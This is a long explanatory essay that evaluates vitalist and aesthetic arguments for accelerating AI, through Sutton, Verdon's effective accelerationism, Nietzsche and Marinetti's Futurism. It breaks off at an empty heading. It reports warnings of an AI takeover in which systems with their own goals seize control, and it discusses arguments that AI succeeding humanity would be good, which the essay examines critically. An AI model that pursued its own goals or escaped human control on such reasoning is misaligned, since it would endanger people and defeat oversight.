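# Aesthetic and vitalist arguments for accelerating AI, and how to evaluate them

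## What vitalist and aesthetic arguments for faster AI claim

Some people who want faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI) argue from greatness, beauty or the growth of life and intelligence, and treat health and wealth as side benefits. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), is a current example. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles, Sutton (2026) called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and concluded that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage and pride are attitudes people take towards a great undertaking, and in that passage Sutton justifies them by AI's place in the history of the universe, without appealing to health or wealth.

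Friedrich Nietzsche and the Italian Futurists made versions of these appeals before computers existed, and since 2022 the appeals have had a vocal following in Silicon Valley.

### Vitalism, aesthetic arguments and the ordinary case for AI

Vitalism here means the view that growth, strength, striving and intensity of life are the main measure of value, not the older biological theory that living things contain a special life force. A vitalist can rank a short, intense life above a long and safe one, and a restless civilisation above a contented one. *The Vitalist Metaphysics of Bergson and Nietzsche*, a doctoral thesis (Meechan, 2018), describes scholarship in which both philosophers reject the idea that life is mainly about useful functioning. On that reading, life is creative activity, and self-preservation alone is a poor account of it.

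An aesthetic argument is one for doing something because it is beautiful, sublime, great or interesting. People often combine aesthetic arguments with vitalist ones, but someone might want a vast machine civilisation because it would be magnificent, without thinking that anyone in it would live more intensely. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the effective accelerationism movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, uses both kinds of argument. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, Verdon asked why anyone would stop now, when we do not even know "all the beautiful things" still to come. Hsu went further and said, without asking whether the creature would be happy, that something will have gone badly wrong if an ape-like creature with a tiny working memory is still in charge in the far future.

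The ordinary case for faster AI is about welfare. AI may find new drugs, cut the cost of goods and services, and take over dull or dangerous work, and every year of delay means some people die or stay poor unnecessarily. Verdon makes this case too. In Hsu's interview, he spoke of longer and healthier lives, lives saved, and a better quality of life for everyone as the systems people rely on become more efficient. These claims are about what happens to people, and an economist or a doctor could check them.

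But Verdon ultimately prefers to measure a civilisation's progress by how much free energy (energy available to do work) it captures, rather than by its welfare. When asked about suffering, he said it is not objective from the standpoint of physics. He sees pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely an organism is to persist, and thinks a society that chased pleasure directly would end up with slot machines, drugs and "brain rot". He favours longer lives but is doubtful about immortality, because he wants the world to keep changing.

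A rough way to tell which case someone is making is to ask whether they would still be enthusiastic without the welfare gains. Verdon largely would be. He hopes for a symbiosis between people and machines and wants to avoid needless suffering on the way, but he also said he was at peace with a future that includes machines with no remaining tie to humans.

Verdon's standard fits oddly with the older vitalism, though. He wants to maximise persistence, which is close to the self-preservation that Nietzsche, in Meechan's reading, looks down on. People who praise life and growth can disagree about what those words mean.

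### The risk argument

According to the risk argument, developers and governments should slow or constrain AI because it may cause catastrophe, including human extinction or permanent loss of control. Companies are building systems that act on their own and may soon outdo people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend. A system with other goals and greater abilities than people could take control and keep it. Because people could not undo that, even a modest chance of it justifies some delay. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, made this case in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth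 as humans do now, and that a president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover next year alone at about one in ten. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned about the same problem at the same event. The heads of the leading companies have accepted part of the argument. On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development, which *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described as a rare agreement among rivals.

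Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out the most detailed plan. Outside evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops so that they could watch safety practices from the inside, and governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate the pace. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

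Amodei also praises the benefits of AI, which is consistent because the welfare case and the risk argument are both about human lives and how well they go. They differ over the odds and over how much harm delay would do, so someone who holds both can weigh one against the other. A committed vitalist instead judges outcomes by the growth of intelligence. By that standard, a future in which AI flourishes and humans dwindle may be a success, and a warning that humans could lose control is less persuasive than Christiano expects.

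### Three meanings of accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" causes a good deal of confusion, because unrelated groups use it.

In philosophy, accelerationism is a family of views that people should speed up technological and capitalist change rather than restrain it. The usual starting point is *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might lie in going further with the movement of the market instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s, Nick Land and a circle of staff and students at the University of Warwick applied that idea to computers and AI. The critic Benjamin Noys, who opposed these views, gave them their present name in 2010. Not all accelerationists like capitalism. In the 2010s, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams wanted to use its technology to get beyond it.

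Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a pro-AI movement started on Twitter in 2022 by Verdon, an account called bayeslord and others. The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and took up AI risk as a leading cause. In a public Twitter conversation, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon said that effective altruism was popular and that they had "decided to troll them a bit". The founders' core principle, as stated there, was to advance civilisation by contributing to "the techno-capital machine" and to refuse to hand control to a few hall monitors. "Techno-capital" is Land's term for markets and technology seen as one self-reinforcing process, so the movement does owe something to the philosophers. This debt was not obvious to everyone when Beff Jezos announced the movement in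 May 2022. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, several users asked what e/acc was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become just a buzzword.

White-supremacist accelerationism is a terrorist doctrine. Its followers believe that modern society is beyond repair, and they use murder and sabotage to bring on a collapse, after which they hope to build all-white states. The man who murdered 51 people at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to the idea. The doctrine goes back to American neo-Nazis of the 1970s, who did not call it accelerationism. Several analysts think the term reached the far right in the 2010s through online circles that read Land, but the doctrine has little else in common with arguments for faster AI. For example, supporters of e/acc measure progress by the energy a civilisation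 captures, while white-supremacist groups encourage attacks on the power grid.

### What the history of an idea can show

Critics of AI accelerationists often point to the movement's intellectual ancestors. *Capitalising on Catastrophe* (Toscano, 2026) lists venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's enthusiasm for "the futurist fascism of Marinetti" among the positions that other critics cite as marks of "technofascism". *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes an AI "cult" and pairs it with the Dark Enlightenment, an anti-democratic current to which Land contributed.

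Toscano and Maréchal mainly ask who holds power and what those people might do with it. The ancestry of those people's ideas is relevant to that question, but not directly to whether Andreessen is right about growth. Inferring that a claim is true or false from its origin is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the ring structure of benzene from a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. The daydream isn't evidence for or against the structure, which chemists confirmed by other means.

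The fallacy also works in an idea's favour. When Hsu asked Verdon to define e/acc, Verdon compared people who find it not human-centred enough to people yelling at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of things. Galileo had observations to support his claim, but the comparison provides none for e/acc.

The origin of a claim does matter when readers are asked to take it on trust. In the same interview, Verdon said he built Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character". He explained that social media rewarded extremes, so whatever his own views on the range from safety to unfettered acceleration, he took the position opposite the prevailing one to create a new pole of opinion. That is a reason to give little weight to how confident the posts sound, but it doesn't change how good their arguments are.

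Tracing a slogan back to its source is also useful because slogans drop their premises. Verdon's is "accelerate or die". In the interview it came from, it rests on the claim that living things that stop adapting die out, the expectation that societies that hold back on AI will too, and the judgement that persisting is what matters. A reader can doubt any one of these and accept the others. The verb "accelerate" has its own history. Nietzsche wrote in a notebook that one should hasten the levelling of European man. Deleuze and Guattari borrowed the phrase for the market, and Land applied it to machines. Each borrower applied the verb to a different process, so each needs a new reason to think that process ends well.

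History can also show what people did when they acted on an idea. Marinetti praised war as well as speed, and he supported Mussolini. This is some evidence of the politics that a taste for struggle can be used to justify, but it is weak because it is only one case and Italy had many other reasons to turn to fascism after the First World War. It also doesn't show whether Marinetti's claims about machines were right.

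### Four kinds of premise

Arguments for acceleration tend to run different sorts of claim together in a single sentence, and each sort needs a different kind of support.

Claims of fact are about how things are or have been. For example, Verdon states that anything lifelike must capture free energy to maintain itself and grow, which biologists would accept. Forecasts are about what will happen, such as Verdon's expectation that people who slow down will lose out to people who do not. Claims of value are about which outcomes are better, as when Verdon holds that the capture of free energy is a better measure of a civilisation than pleasure and pain. Claims about character are about what a person should admire or be, such as Sutton's call for courage, pride and a sense of adventure. Someone can agree that courage is admirable and still think that a given project does not deserve courage.

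Facts and forecasts alone can't establish what people should do. That conclusion also needs at least one premise about what is good or right, a point philosophers usually credit to David Hume. Verdon says that e/acc describes what is good from first principles, starting from physics. If Hume is right, the argument also relies on a value premise, and evaluating the argument involves finding that premise.

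Sutton's reasoning has a similar gap. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he offered four tenets at a conference in 2025: the world has no consensus, people will eventually create true intelligence, that intelligence will surpass today's humans, and power flows to the most intelligent agents. He then urged his listeners to embrace AI with courage and pride. The first tenet is a factual claim, and the rest are forecasts or close to it. An opponent could accept all four and still dread the outcome. To rule that out, Sutton needs a further premise, that the outcome is good or at least admirable.

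Sorting the premises also reveals conflicts between them. Verdon told Hsu that nobody can stop progress and that things will go where they are going regardless. Later in the interview, he said that the world is far more steerable than most people think, and he took credit for helping to steer policy away from regulating AI. The two statements are consistent if the destination is fixed and only the pace and manner can change. In that case, inevitability is no reason to hurry, and the argument for acceleration must show why sooner is better.

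### The six cases

Friedrich Nietzsche, in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* (1883–85) and other books of the 1880s, contrasted a hoped-for higher kind of being with the "last man", who is comfortable and safe and no longer wants anything great. The poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti praised speed, machines and struggle in the Futurist manifesto of 1909. Nick Land has argued since the 1990s for letting capital and machines escape human control. Effective accelerationists have based their case for growth on thermodynamics since May 2022. Marc Andreessen argued in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 that societies that stop growing stagnate and decline. Advocates of AI succession, including Google co-founder Larry Page in the 2010s and Sutton in talks since 2023, hold that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence.

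## Nietzsche on the last man, the overman and hastening nihilism

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900) was a German philosopher who wrote most of his major books in the ten years before his mental collapse in January 1889. People who argue about AI today use three of his ideas: the last man, the overman and ressentiment. Some also cite a private note in which he wrote that the levelling of Europe should go faster. Linking these ideas to AI always needs extra premises, because he wasn't writing about thinking machines.

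### The tightrope and the last man

Nietzsche's *Thus Spake Zarathustra* begins with the hermit Zarathustra coming down from ten years alone in the mountains and preaching in a market square, where a crowd has gathered to watch a tightrope walker. He tells them about the overman (*Übermensch*, also translated as "superman" or "overhuman"), a higher kind of being to which humanity is meant to lead. He says that man is a rope over an abyss, stretched between the animal and the overman, and that man's greatness lies in being "a bridge and not a goal". He says very little about what the overman would be like, and much more about the people he loves, who are willing to perish so that the overman may one day live.

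The crowd laughs, so Zarathustra tries to shame them by describing the most contemptible creature he can think of, the last man. The last man has left the places where it is hard to live. He works as a pastime but takes care not to tire himself. Nobody is rich or poor, everybody wants the same things, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily. The last man looks after his health, takes a little poison for pleasant dreams, and lives longer than anyone before him. Zarathustra objects that the last man, though not miserable, no longer longs for anything beyond himself and can't even despise himself for it. The crowd shouts that they want to become last men and that Zarathustra can keep his overman.

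Then the tightrope walker sets out. When he is halfway across, a buffoon runs after him, calls him lazy, accuses him of blocking the way for someone better, and leaps over him. The walker loses his balance and falls. Zarathustra tells the dying man that making danger his calling was not contemptible, and promises to bury him. The buffoon is the only character in the prologue who demands more speed, and Nietzsche has him yell like a devil as he jumps.

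### Ressentiment

In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche used the French word *ressentiment* for the resentment of the weak, which turns into moral condemnation of strength. He thought that ancient nobles first called themselves good, and called others bad only as an afterthought. People too weak to strike back began instead by calling their masters evil, and concluded that they themselves were good because they were harmless. He illustrated this with lambs, who understandably dislike birds of prey, but turn their own weakness into a virtue when they blame the birds for being what they are and take credit for being different.

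In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche had blamed the Church for spreading this reversal and for casting suspicion on beauty and on everything "manly, conquering, and imperious". In a notebook he also argued that the reversal was to be expected. Raising humanity to its highest power would require an enormous number of people to serve that goal, he wrote, so the weaker ones naturally side against it and invent a morality that condemns it.

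An admirer of builders and founders can easily use this idea against people who want AI slowed down, by saying that those who can't build are moralising against those who can. That is the genetic fallacy again, and Nietzsche saw the problem. In a part of *The Gay Science* added in 1887, he wrote that even if a morality grew out of an error, that would not settle its worth. Envy is also an unlikely explanation for the warnings of some critics, such as Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind current AI.

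### The note on levelling

Later accelerationists like a sentence in section 898 of *The Will to Power*, where Nietzsche writes that the levelling of the people of Europe is a great process that nobody should arrest, and that "it should even be accelerated" (in Project Gutenberg's text of the old English translation). He wrote this in a notebook in autumn 1887 and never published it. He had planned a book called *The Will to Power* but abandoned it, and his sister and other editors assembled the volume from his notebooks after his death.

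By levelling he means that Europeans are becoming more alike and, in his view, smaller. He explains in the rest of the note that he wants more of it because the levelled population will need a justification, and the only possible one is to serve a "higher and sovereign race" that stands on its shoulders. He wants educators to start cultivating this race deliberately, by isolating its members and training them in values opposite to the accepted ones. It should be strong in will, responsibility, self-reliance and the ability to set its own aims, all of which are weakening in the levelled majority. Nietzsche wants this race not only to rule but also to have energy left over for beauty, bravery, culture, manners and abstract thought.

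So Nietzsche wants to hasten the process that produces last men. He proposes to have more of them, sooner, as a base for something else, which makes the note awkward for anyone who regards the last man as the enemy. The note is also weak evidence of his settled opinion, because he chose not to publish it. However, the idea that the many exist for the sake of the few also appears in his published work. In 1886 he wrote that a healthy aristocracy accepts the sacrifice of countless people for the aristocracy's benefit.

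Deleuze and Guattari borrowed the phrase as "accelerate the process", which Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) discusses. Other readers say that Nietzsche wanted to hasten nihilism, the loss of belief that life has any purpose or value. The word "nihilism" does not appear in section 898, and this reading draws on other passages, in which he treats nihilism as a stage between old values and new ones. Someone who sees it that way might well want to get through the stage quickly. Horvath and Lovász (2025), in *Transhumanist Nietzsche?*, describe his distinction between passive nihilism, which comes from exhaustion and leaves people wanting only calm, and active nihilism, which comes from strength and destroys worn-out values to make room for new ones.

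Nietzsche was more careful in practice than the slogan suggests. A few pages on in the same collection, he writes that the conditions for producing the highest human beings are a thousand times too complicated to foresee and that failure is very likely. He says that an enormous amount of work must be done before anyone can think of acting, and that the most advisable course is "a cautious exploitation" of present conditions.

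### The argument in steps

Nietzsche rarely argued in steps, but a fair reconstruction of his case against the last man, in its strongest form, is:

1. Comfort and safety are good, but they are not the highest goods.
2. A culture that treats them as the highest goods loses the capacity for greatness.
3. Part of humanity's worth lies in what it makes possible beyond itself.
4. So people should accept some danger for the sake of something higher.

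The first step is a value claim that many people who have never read Nietzsche would accept. Few parents want a child to be safe and nothing else. The second is a factual claim about how cultures develop, which Nietzsche supports more with a memorable picture than with evidence. The third is another value claim, milder than Zarathustra's. The word "part" leaves room for people to matter for their own sake, which "a bridge and not a goal" hardly does. The conclusion that some danger is worth accepting is also modest, because it leaves open how much danger and what kind.

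None of the four steps concerns technology. They would equally support a mission to Mars, a severe school or a religious order. To get from them to faster AI, someone has to add that AI is the higher thing or leads to it, that hurrying helps, and that the risk is worth taking. Zarathustra comes closest to this when he praises the person who "laboureth and inventeth" to build a house for the overman. In a late note, Nietzsche adds that science aims to enslave nature, and that this will give people the leisure to develop into "something new and more lofty". In both passages, technology creates the conditions for people themselves to become something higher.

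The third step can also support caution. If humanity matters because of what may come after it, then a catastrophe that destroyed humanity first would prevent what makes it matter. A Nietzschean could therefore share Christiano's fear of an AI takeover, but for a different reason: higher beings would never come to exist. This reason would not apply to a Nietzschean who thinks the machines would be those higher beings.

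### Whether Nietzsche would have wanted human enhancement

Scholars have argued since 2005 over whether Nietzsche was an ancestor of transhumanism, the movement that advocates using technology to go beyond present human limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, started the dispute by denying it. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that Nietzsche had in mind personal growth and cultural refinement in exceptional individuals, not technological transformation. Bostrom added that because transhumanism grew out of the Enlightenment and is concerned with everyone's welfare, it probably has at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill, whom Nietzsche despised, as with Nietzsche.

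Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*, replied that the similarities are fundamental. Both Nietzsche and the transhumanists think human nature can change, respect science, and want people to surpass themselves. Nietzsche names no technological means of doing so, but Sorgner points out that he doesn't exclude them either. Because Nietzsche also admired courage, Sorgner cannot rule out that he would have favoured genetic engineering, especially if it is a form of education. This cautious conclusion rests partly on Nietzsche's silence about technologies that didn't exist in his lifetime. Horvath and Lovász object that nobody can infer a hidden view from the absence of an explicit one.

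Max More, who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, made a narrower claim with better evidence. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) reported that Nietzsche had directly influenced the essays in which he set out transhumanism around 1990. That settles the question of influence, but More also says that transhumanists borrowed very selectively and had to leave out eternal recurrence, the thought that one's life will repeat forever exactly as it was. Nietzsche used this thought to test whether a person could affirm life, and More concedes that Nietzsche considered it inseparable from the overman.

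Critics of the link think this omission is fatal to it. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, Hauskeller (2010) describes an overhuman as someone strong enough to accept reality as it is, including pain, and to want nothing different. Transhumanists, by contrast, hope to change a great deal. Hauskeller also quotes Nietzsche's remark that bettering humanity was the last thing he would promise. Horvath and Lovász similarly argue that *amor fati*, the love of one's fate, rules out a transhumanist reading of Nietzsche.

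That seems too strong. If loving fate meant leaving everything alone, it would also rule out the hard schooling and self-discipline that Nietzsche constantly recommends. The critics have a stronger case about aims. Most transhumanists think that less suffering and longer life make a future worth wanting, and Nietzsche did not. Elise Bohan, who sides with Bostrom, notes that even More and Sorgner concede that the connection between Nietzsche and transhumanism is fairly weak. By 2016, according to Manuel Knoll, Sorgner was defending a "weak Nietzschean transhumanism".

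This whole dispute is about changing people. Sorgner's main example is parents who choose their children's genes. Building a separate machine that is cleverer than people is a different project, and someone could accept everything Sorgner says about genes without thinking Nietzsche would have wanted such a machine.

### Whether the technologists are last men

Nicholas Low, a scholar of Nietzsche, has applied the argument to Silicon Valley. In a reflection for a Harvard centre for the study of religion, Low (2024) complained that people were unlearning their humility before superhuman beings and claiming superhumanity as a birthright. His May 2026 essay in The Point, *Superhuman Fantasies*, criticises Andreessen, who had named the last man as an enemy.

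Low writes that, for the older Nietzsche, the central human problem is meaningless suffering. Religions promised to redeem it, and modern people moved the same hope to science and technology, but the overman would not need that promise. Low's best evidence is a later scene in *Zarathustra* in which a shepherd, choking on a black snake that has crawled into his throat, bites off its head and jumps up laughing, "no longer human". The snake stands for meaningless suffering, and the shepherd is transformed because he no longer sees such suffering as an objection to life. Technologists who dream of ending suffering and removing every threat to well-being are doing the opposite, so Low considers them the last men "par excellence". He grants that Nietzsche was an accelerationist "in his own way", because Nietzsche thought the only way through nihilism was to radicalise it, but that meant embracing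 human limits.

City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, reached a similar verdict, though it is friendlier to technology. It argued in its reply to Andreessen that the last man is a by-product of technological abundance, and that Nietzsche would have dismissed techno-optimism as another secular form of Christianity, with engineers building the Kingdom of Heaven on Earth. If abundance does produce last men, faster growth will produce more of them, whatever its supporters intend.

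Low's charge works best against people who promise an end to suffering. It works less well against Verdon, who distrusts the pursuit of pleasure as much as Nietzsche did. Wanting to cure a disease doesn't make someone a last man either, since a doctor can fight malaria without believing that a life with pain in it is worthless. But Low does show that people can't consistently use "last man" as an insult while offering comfort, safety and long life as the main reasons for building AI, because the last man already has these.

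### Who bears the danger

Nietzsche's argument might still be a good one, whatever he would have thought of AI. But the people he praises for courage mostly risk themselves. The tightrope walker chose his dangerous trade. In the late notes, Nietzsche writes that a man should "run risks with himself", and he describes people who stake their lives out of high spirits and curiosity about their own strength. A company that builds a system which might escape control is also staking the lives of several billion people who have not chosen that risk.

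Nietzsche would reply that the demand for consent wrongly assumes that people count equally. He says he abhors Mill's "vulgarity" in holding that what is right for one man is right for another, and he regards the majority as a foundation on which a higher type can stand. This reply is consistent, but anyone who uses it also has to accept his ranking of human beings, and few advocates of AI would tell the public that it is such a foundation. In section 898, only the higher race justifies the levelled one, so if the higher race never appears, the sacrifice was for nothing even by Nietzsche's standard.

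A gentler reply is that delay costs lives too, but that is the ordinary welfare argument and no longer a Nietzschean one.

### Whether greatness needs danger

Nietzsche himself provides some of the best evidence that it does not. In *The Wanderer and His Shadow* (1880), he compares the makers of democratic Europe to labourers building dams and walls. The work is dusty and makes them a little dull, but it protects the orchards of culture from being washed away overnight, and a great gardener can start only when the walls are finished. He wants foundations so secure that the future can build on them "without danger".

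Goethe is another difficulty. Nietzsche admired him above almost everyone, and Sorgner calls him Nietzsche's best example of a higher human being, but Goethe spent most of his adult life as a well-paid official at the court of Weimar.

A Nietzschean can answer that Goethe struggled with himself, and that danger includes more than the risk of being killed. Nietzsche says that a philosopher who craves danger chooses "the adventures of speculation". He also saw that people who build walls to protect a garden tend to mistake the walls for the final goal. People who grow up safely behind them may forget that the walls were meant for a garden, as the last man has.

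This is a good answer that makes the argument more plausible, but it also changes what the argument supports. If greatness needs difficulty, independence and hard goals, a society can provide those without risking its own survival. The chance of an AI takeover doesn't train anybody's courage, because for nearly everyone it is something that might happen to them, like an asteroid strike.

### Whether a machine can do it for us

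Self-overcoming, for Nietzsche, means mastering one's own drives and habits and making something better of them. He complains that schools test everything except whether a person can will something and keep a promise. It is hard to see how anyone could delegate self-overcoming to a machine. Someone who has a machine write a symphony gets a new symphony but has overcome nothing. Technology should be part of self-overcoming, according to More, but only if people integrate it "firmly with will and self-assertion". Experiments can test whether people who use AI keep their skills and initiative.

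One Nietzschean reply is that machines can take over drudgery and free people for harder things, as in Nietzsche's note on science and leisure. This works for people who use their leisure that way, but the last man has plenty of leisure and uses it for small pleasures.

The bolder reply is that humanity as a whole is doing the overcoming. The prologue gives this real support, since Zarathustra says there that he loves those who go under so that something higher can live, and the engineers who build a superior mind might be such people. But later in the book he says that there are many ways to overcome man, and that only a buffoon thinks man can be leapt over. This seems to recall the buffoon in the prologue who leaps over a tightrope walker, causing him to fall to his death.

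Nietzsche ranks "I will" above "Thou shalt" and wants his stronger race to set its own aims, so an AI that reliably obeys its makers would not meet his standard, however clever it was. An AI that chose its own goals and had the strength to pursue them would be the system that Christiano and Hinton are warning about. A consistent Nietzschean might welcome it anyway, but would then have to explain why its goals should include any of the beauty, bravery and culture that were supposed to justify the risk.

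## Marinetti and the Futurist praise of speed and struggle

Filippo Tommaso Marinetti (1876–1944), a rich Italian poet living in Milan, praised danger and machines together, whereas Nietzsche had praised danger without having machines in mind. On 20 February 1909 the Paris newspaper *Le Figaro* printed Marinetti's manifesto for a new movement, Futurism, on its front page. Marinetti denied owing much to Nietzsche. He complained that the overman came out of the dust of libraries, whereas the Futurist would be a pupil of the machine. Futurism lasted until Marinetti's death, and its members acted on much of what they wrote, so its history provides a test of their ideas.

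### The manifesto of 1909

*The Founding and Manifesto of Futurism* (Marinetti, 1909) opens with the story of a car crash. Marinetti and his friends have been up all night arguing when they hear cars under the window. They race through the streets and run over watchdogs, which curl under the tyres "like collars under a flatiron". Two cyclists, whom Marinetti compares to two convincing but contradictory arguments, wobble into his path, and his car lands upside down in a ditch. He gulps down the factory sludge with delight. A crowd hauls out the car, which leaves its "heavy framework of good sense" in the mud and runs again. Bruised and filthy, the friends then declare their eleven points.

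In the manifesto's early points, Marinetti praises danger, courage and revolt, and announces a new beauty, "the beauty of speed". He finds a roaring car more beautiful than the Victory of Samothrace, a Greek statue in the Louvre. In the seventh point he writes that there is no beauty except in struggle and that a masterpiece must be aggressive. In the ninth he glorifies war, "the world's only hygiene", together with militarism, patriotism and "scorn for woman". He also wants to destroy museums and libraries. He calls museums cemeteries, though he would allow one visit a year, as people visit graves.

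Marinetti expects the same treatment for himself. He writes that the oldest Futurist is thirty (he was 32), and that when they are forty, younger and stronger men will throw them away like useless manuscripts. He adds, "we want it to happen!" His novel *Mafarka the Futurist* takes this further. Its hero, an Arab warlord who conquers black African armies, builds a winged mechanical son without any woman's help, and the son kills him. Bodleian Libraries' *Futurism, Fascism, and the Art of War* (2015) calls the story's racial stereotyping shocking.

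### The case for welcoming the new

Futurism contains a serious aesthetic argument that doesn't depend on its praise of war or its insults. New technology gives people experiences that nobody had before, such as the view from an aeroplane or a city lit all night, and these let artists make things that earlier artists could not have imagined. Nobody can say in advance what the new works will be worth, because people learn how to judge them only by living with them. A culture that accepts only what has already proved its worth will therefore make no new masterpieces. So people should welcome new things before they can prove them useful.

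The Futurists' own work supports much of this. Marinetti said he got the idea of breaking up syntax while sitting on the petrol tank of an aeroplane. In the *Technical Manifesto of Futurist Literature* (1912) he promised that "words-in-freedom" would bring writers to the essence of matter. He then used them, in scattered type of many sizes, to reproduce the noise of a siege he had watched as a reporter. Giacomo Balla painted a passing car as a set of lines, some of them representing its sound, and continued the picture onto the frame. Umberto Boccioni sculpted a striding figure whose body seems to stream out behind it. The painter Luigi Russolo argued that orchestras offered too few sounds for listeners used to engines, and built boxes that howled and crackled. Historians of electronic music often start with him. Antonio Sant'Elia drew a city of stepped towers with outside lifts, rising over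 several levels of road and rail. Nobody built it, but architects and film designers have borrowed from the drawings ever since.

Futurism was also broader than Marinetti's slogans. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Modernism records Futurist manifestos on music, sculpture and architecture, and one on lust and femininity by a woman, Valentine de Saint-Point.

The argument's weak step is about preservation. Carlo Carrà, one of the leading Futurist painters, published an essay on the medieval painter Giotto in 1916. According to 1914-1918-online's *Art (Italy)* (2015), he was trying to balance art and tradition, and the next year he began working with Giorgio de Chirico. De Chirico's dreamlike squares and statues owed a lot to the past, and the Surrealists learned from them. Carrà made something new from the "cemeteries" that Marinetti wanted to flood. Futurist art has itself been preserved, and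 Boccioni's striding figure now appears on Italy's 20-cent coin.

The argument also works best where mistakes do little harm. A failed painting wastes some canvas and a few weeks, but if the Futurists had flooded the museums, nobody could have recovered the paintings. The case for welcoming the unproven is good when artists want to play with a new image generator, and much weaker when a company wants to build a system that people might not be able to switch off.

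### What the Futurists did in the war

Marinetti reported on Italy's invasion of Libya in 1911 and delighted in having killed three Arab soldiers himself. Italy stayed neutral when the First World War began, and the Futurists were among the first to demonstrate for joining the war. The police arrested Marinetti, Boccioni and Russolo in Milan in September 1914. They arrested Marinetti again in Rome the following spring, with Benito Mussolini, a former socialist editor who also wanted war.

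Italy entered the war in May 1915. Marinetti, Boccioni, Russolo and Sant'Elia joined a battalion of volunteer cyclists. The Conversation's *How the Italian avant-garde survived the trenches of World War I* describes 600 of these cyclists riding through Milan in July while onlookers showered them with sweets and cigarettes. In October they helped Alpine troops capture Dosso Casina, near Lake Garda. The army disbanded the battalion soon afterwards, according to Fantastic Writers and the Great War's *Filippo Tommaso Marinetti in the Great War*.

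Boccioni's letters, quoted in 1914-1918-online, show how one Futurist's view of the war changed. In October 1915 he wrote that he had marched for up to twenty hours without food, drink or sleep ("Terrible!") and that grenades and shrapnel had rained down constantly ("Beautiful!"). He mentioned the men's fits of crying but also their magnificent courage. Shortly before his death he wrote that he would come out of the war with contempt for everything that was not art, and that everything he saw was a game compared to a brushstroke. He died in August 1916, aged 33, after falling from a horse. Sant'Elia died in an attack that October, aged 28. Russolo and Marinetti were both wounded.

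If war cleansed a culture, it should have strengthened Futurism. The war did win the Futurists some public respect, because people who had laughed at them admired their service. But the movement lost its best sculptor and its leading architect, and its members produced little war art because they were busy fighting. In spring 1919 Marinetti staged a large exhibition to show that the movement had survived. The Conversation points out that he left out the works of members who had died.

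These men took the risk themselves, as Nietzsche's tightrope walker did, but they had also campaigned to send others to war. About 600,000 Italian soldiers died, most of them conscripts who had never asked for a more heroic culture. Marinetti still believed in struggle after the war, and in his novel about its last year he celebrates his armoured car as a lover and exalts the "inevitable massacre" of healthy young men.

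### From Futurism to Fascism

Mussolini founded the Fasci di Combattimento, which later became the Fascist party, in Milan on 23 March 1919, and Marinetti was there. On 15 April Fascists burned the offices of the socialist newspaper *Avanti!*, according to the timeline at Dialectics of Modernity. The programme usually called the Fascist Manifesto followed in June. Historians commonly credit it to Marinetti and the trade unionist Alceste De Ambris. It demanded votes for women, an eight-hour day, a minimum wage and a heavy tax on capital. The Fascists won no seats in that November's election.

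Marinetti resigned in 1920, when Mussolini was reconciling with the monarchy and the Church, both of which Marinetti wanted to get rid of. But he supported the regime once Mussolini was in power, accepted a seat in its academy, and volunteered for the invasion of Ethiopia and, at 65, for the Russian front. He died in December 1944 in the rump state that Mussolini ran under German protection.

Historians disagree about how well Futurism and Fascism fitted together. Cioli, in *The European avant-gardes and Italian fascism*, reports that art historians tend to think the regime isolated Futurism, while other historians often call it an essential part of Italy's move to totalitarianism. *The Fascist-Futurist Challenge* describes a similar split. One view is that many Futurists lost faith when Mussolini embraced the Church, the monarchy and ancient Rome, while a more recent view is that Marinetti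 in particular moved ever closer to Fascism. Both could be true, since other Futurists left politics and he didn't. The regime's 1938 racial laws gained little support among Futurists, but L'Arengario Studio Bibliografico, an Italian bookseller, notes that with rare exceptions they didn't firmly oppose the laws either.

### The Russian comparison

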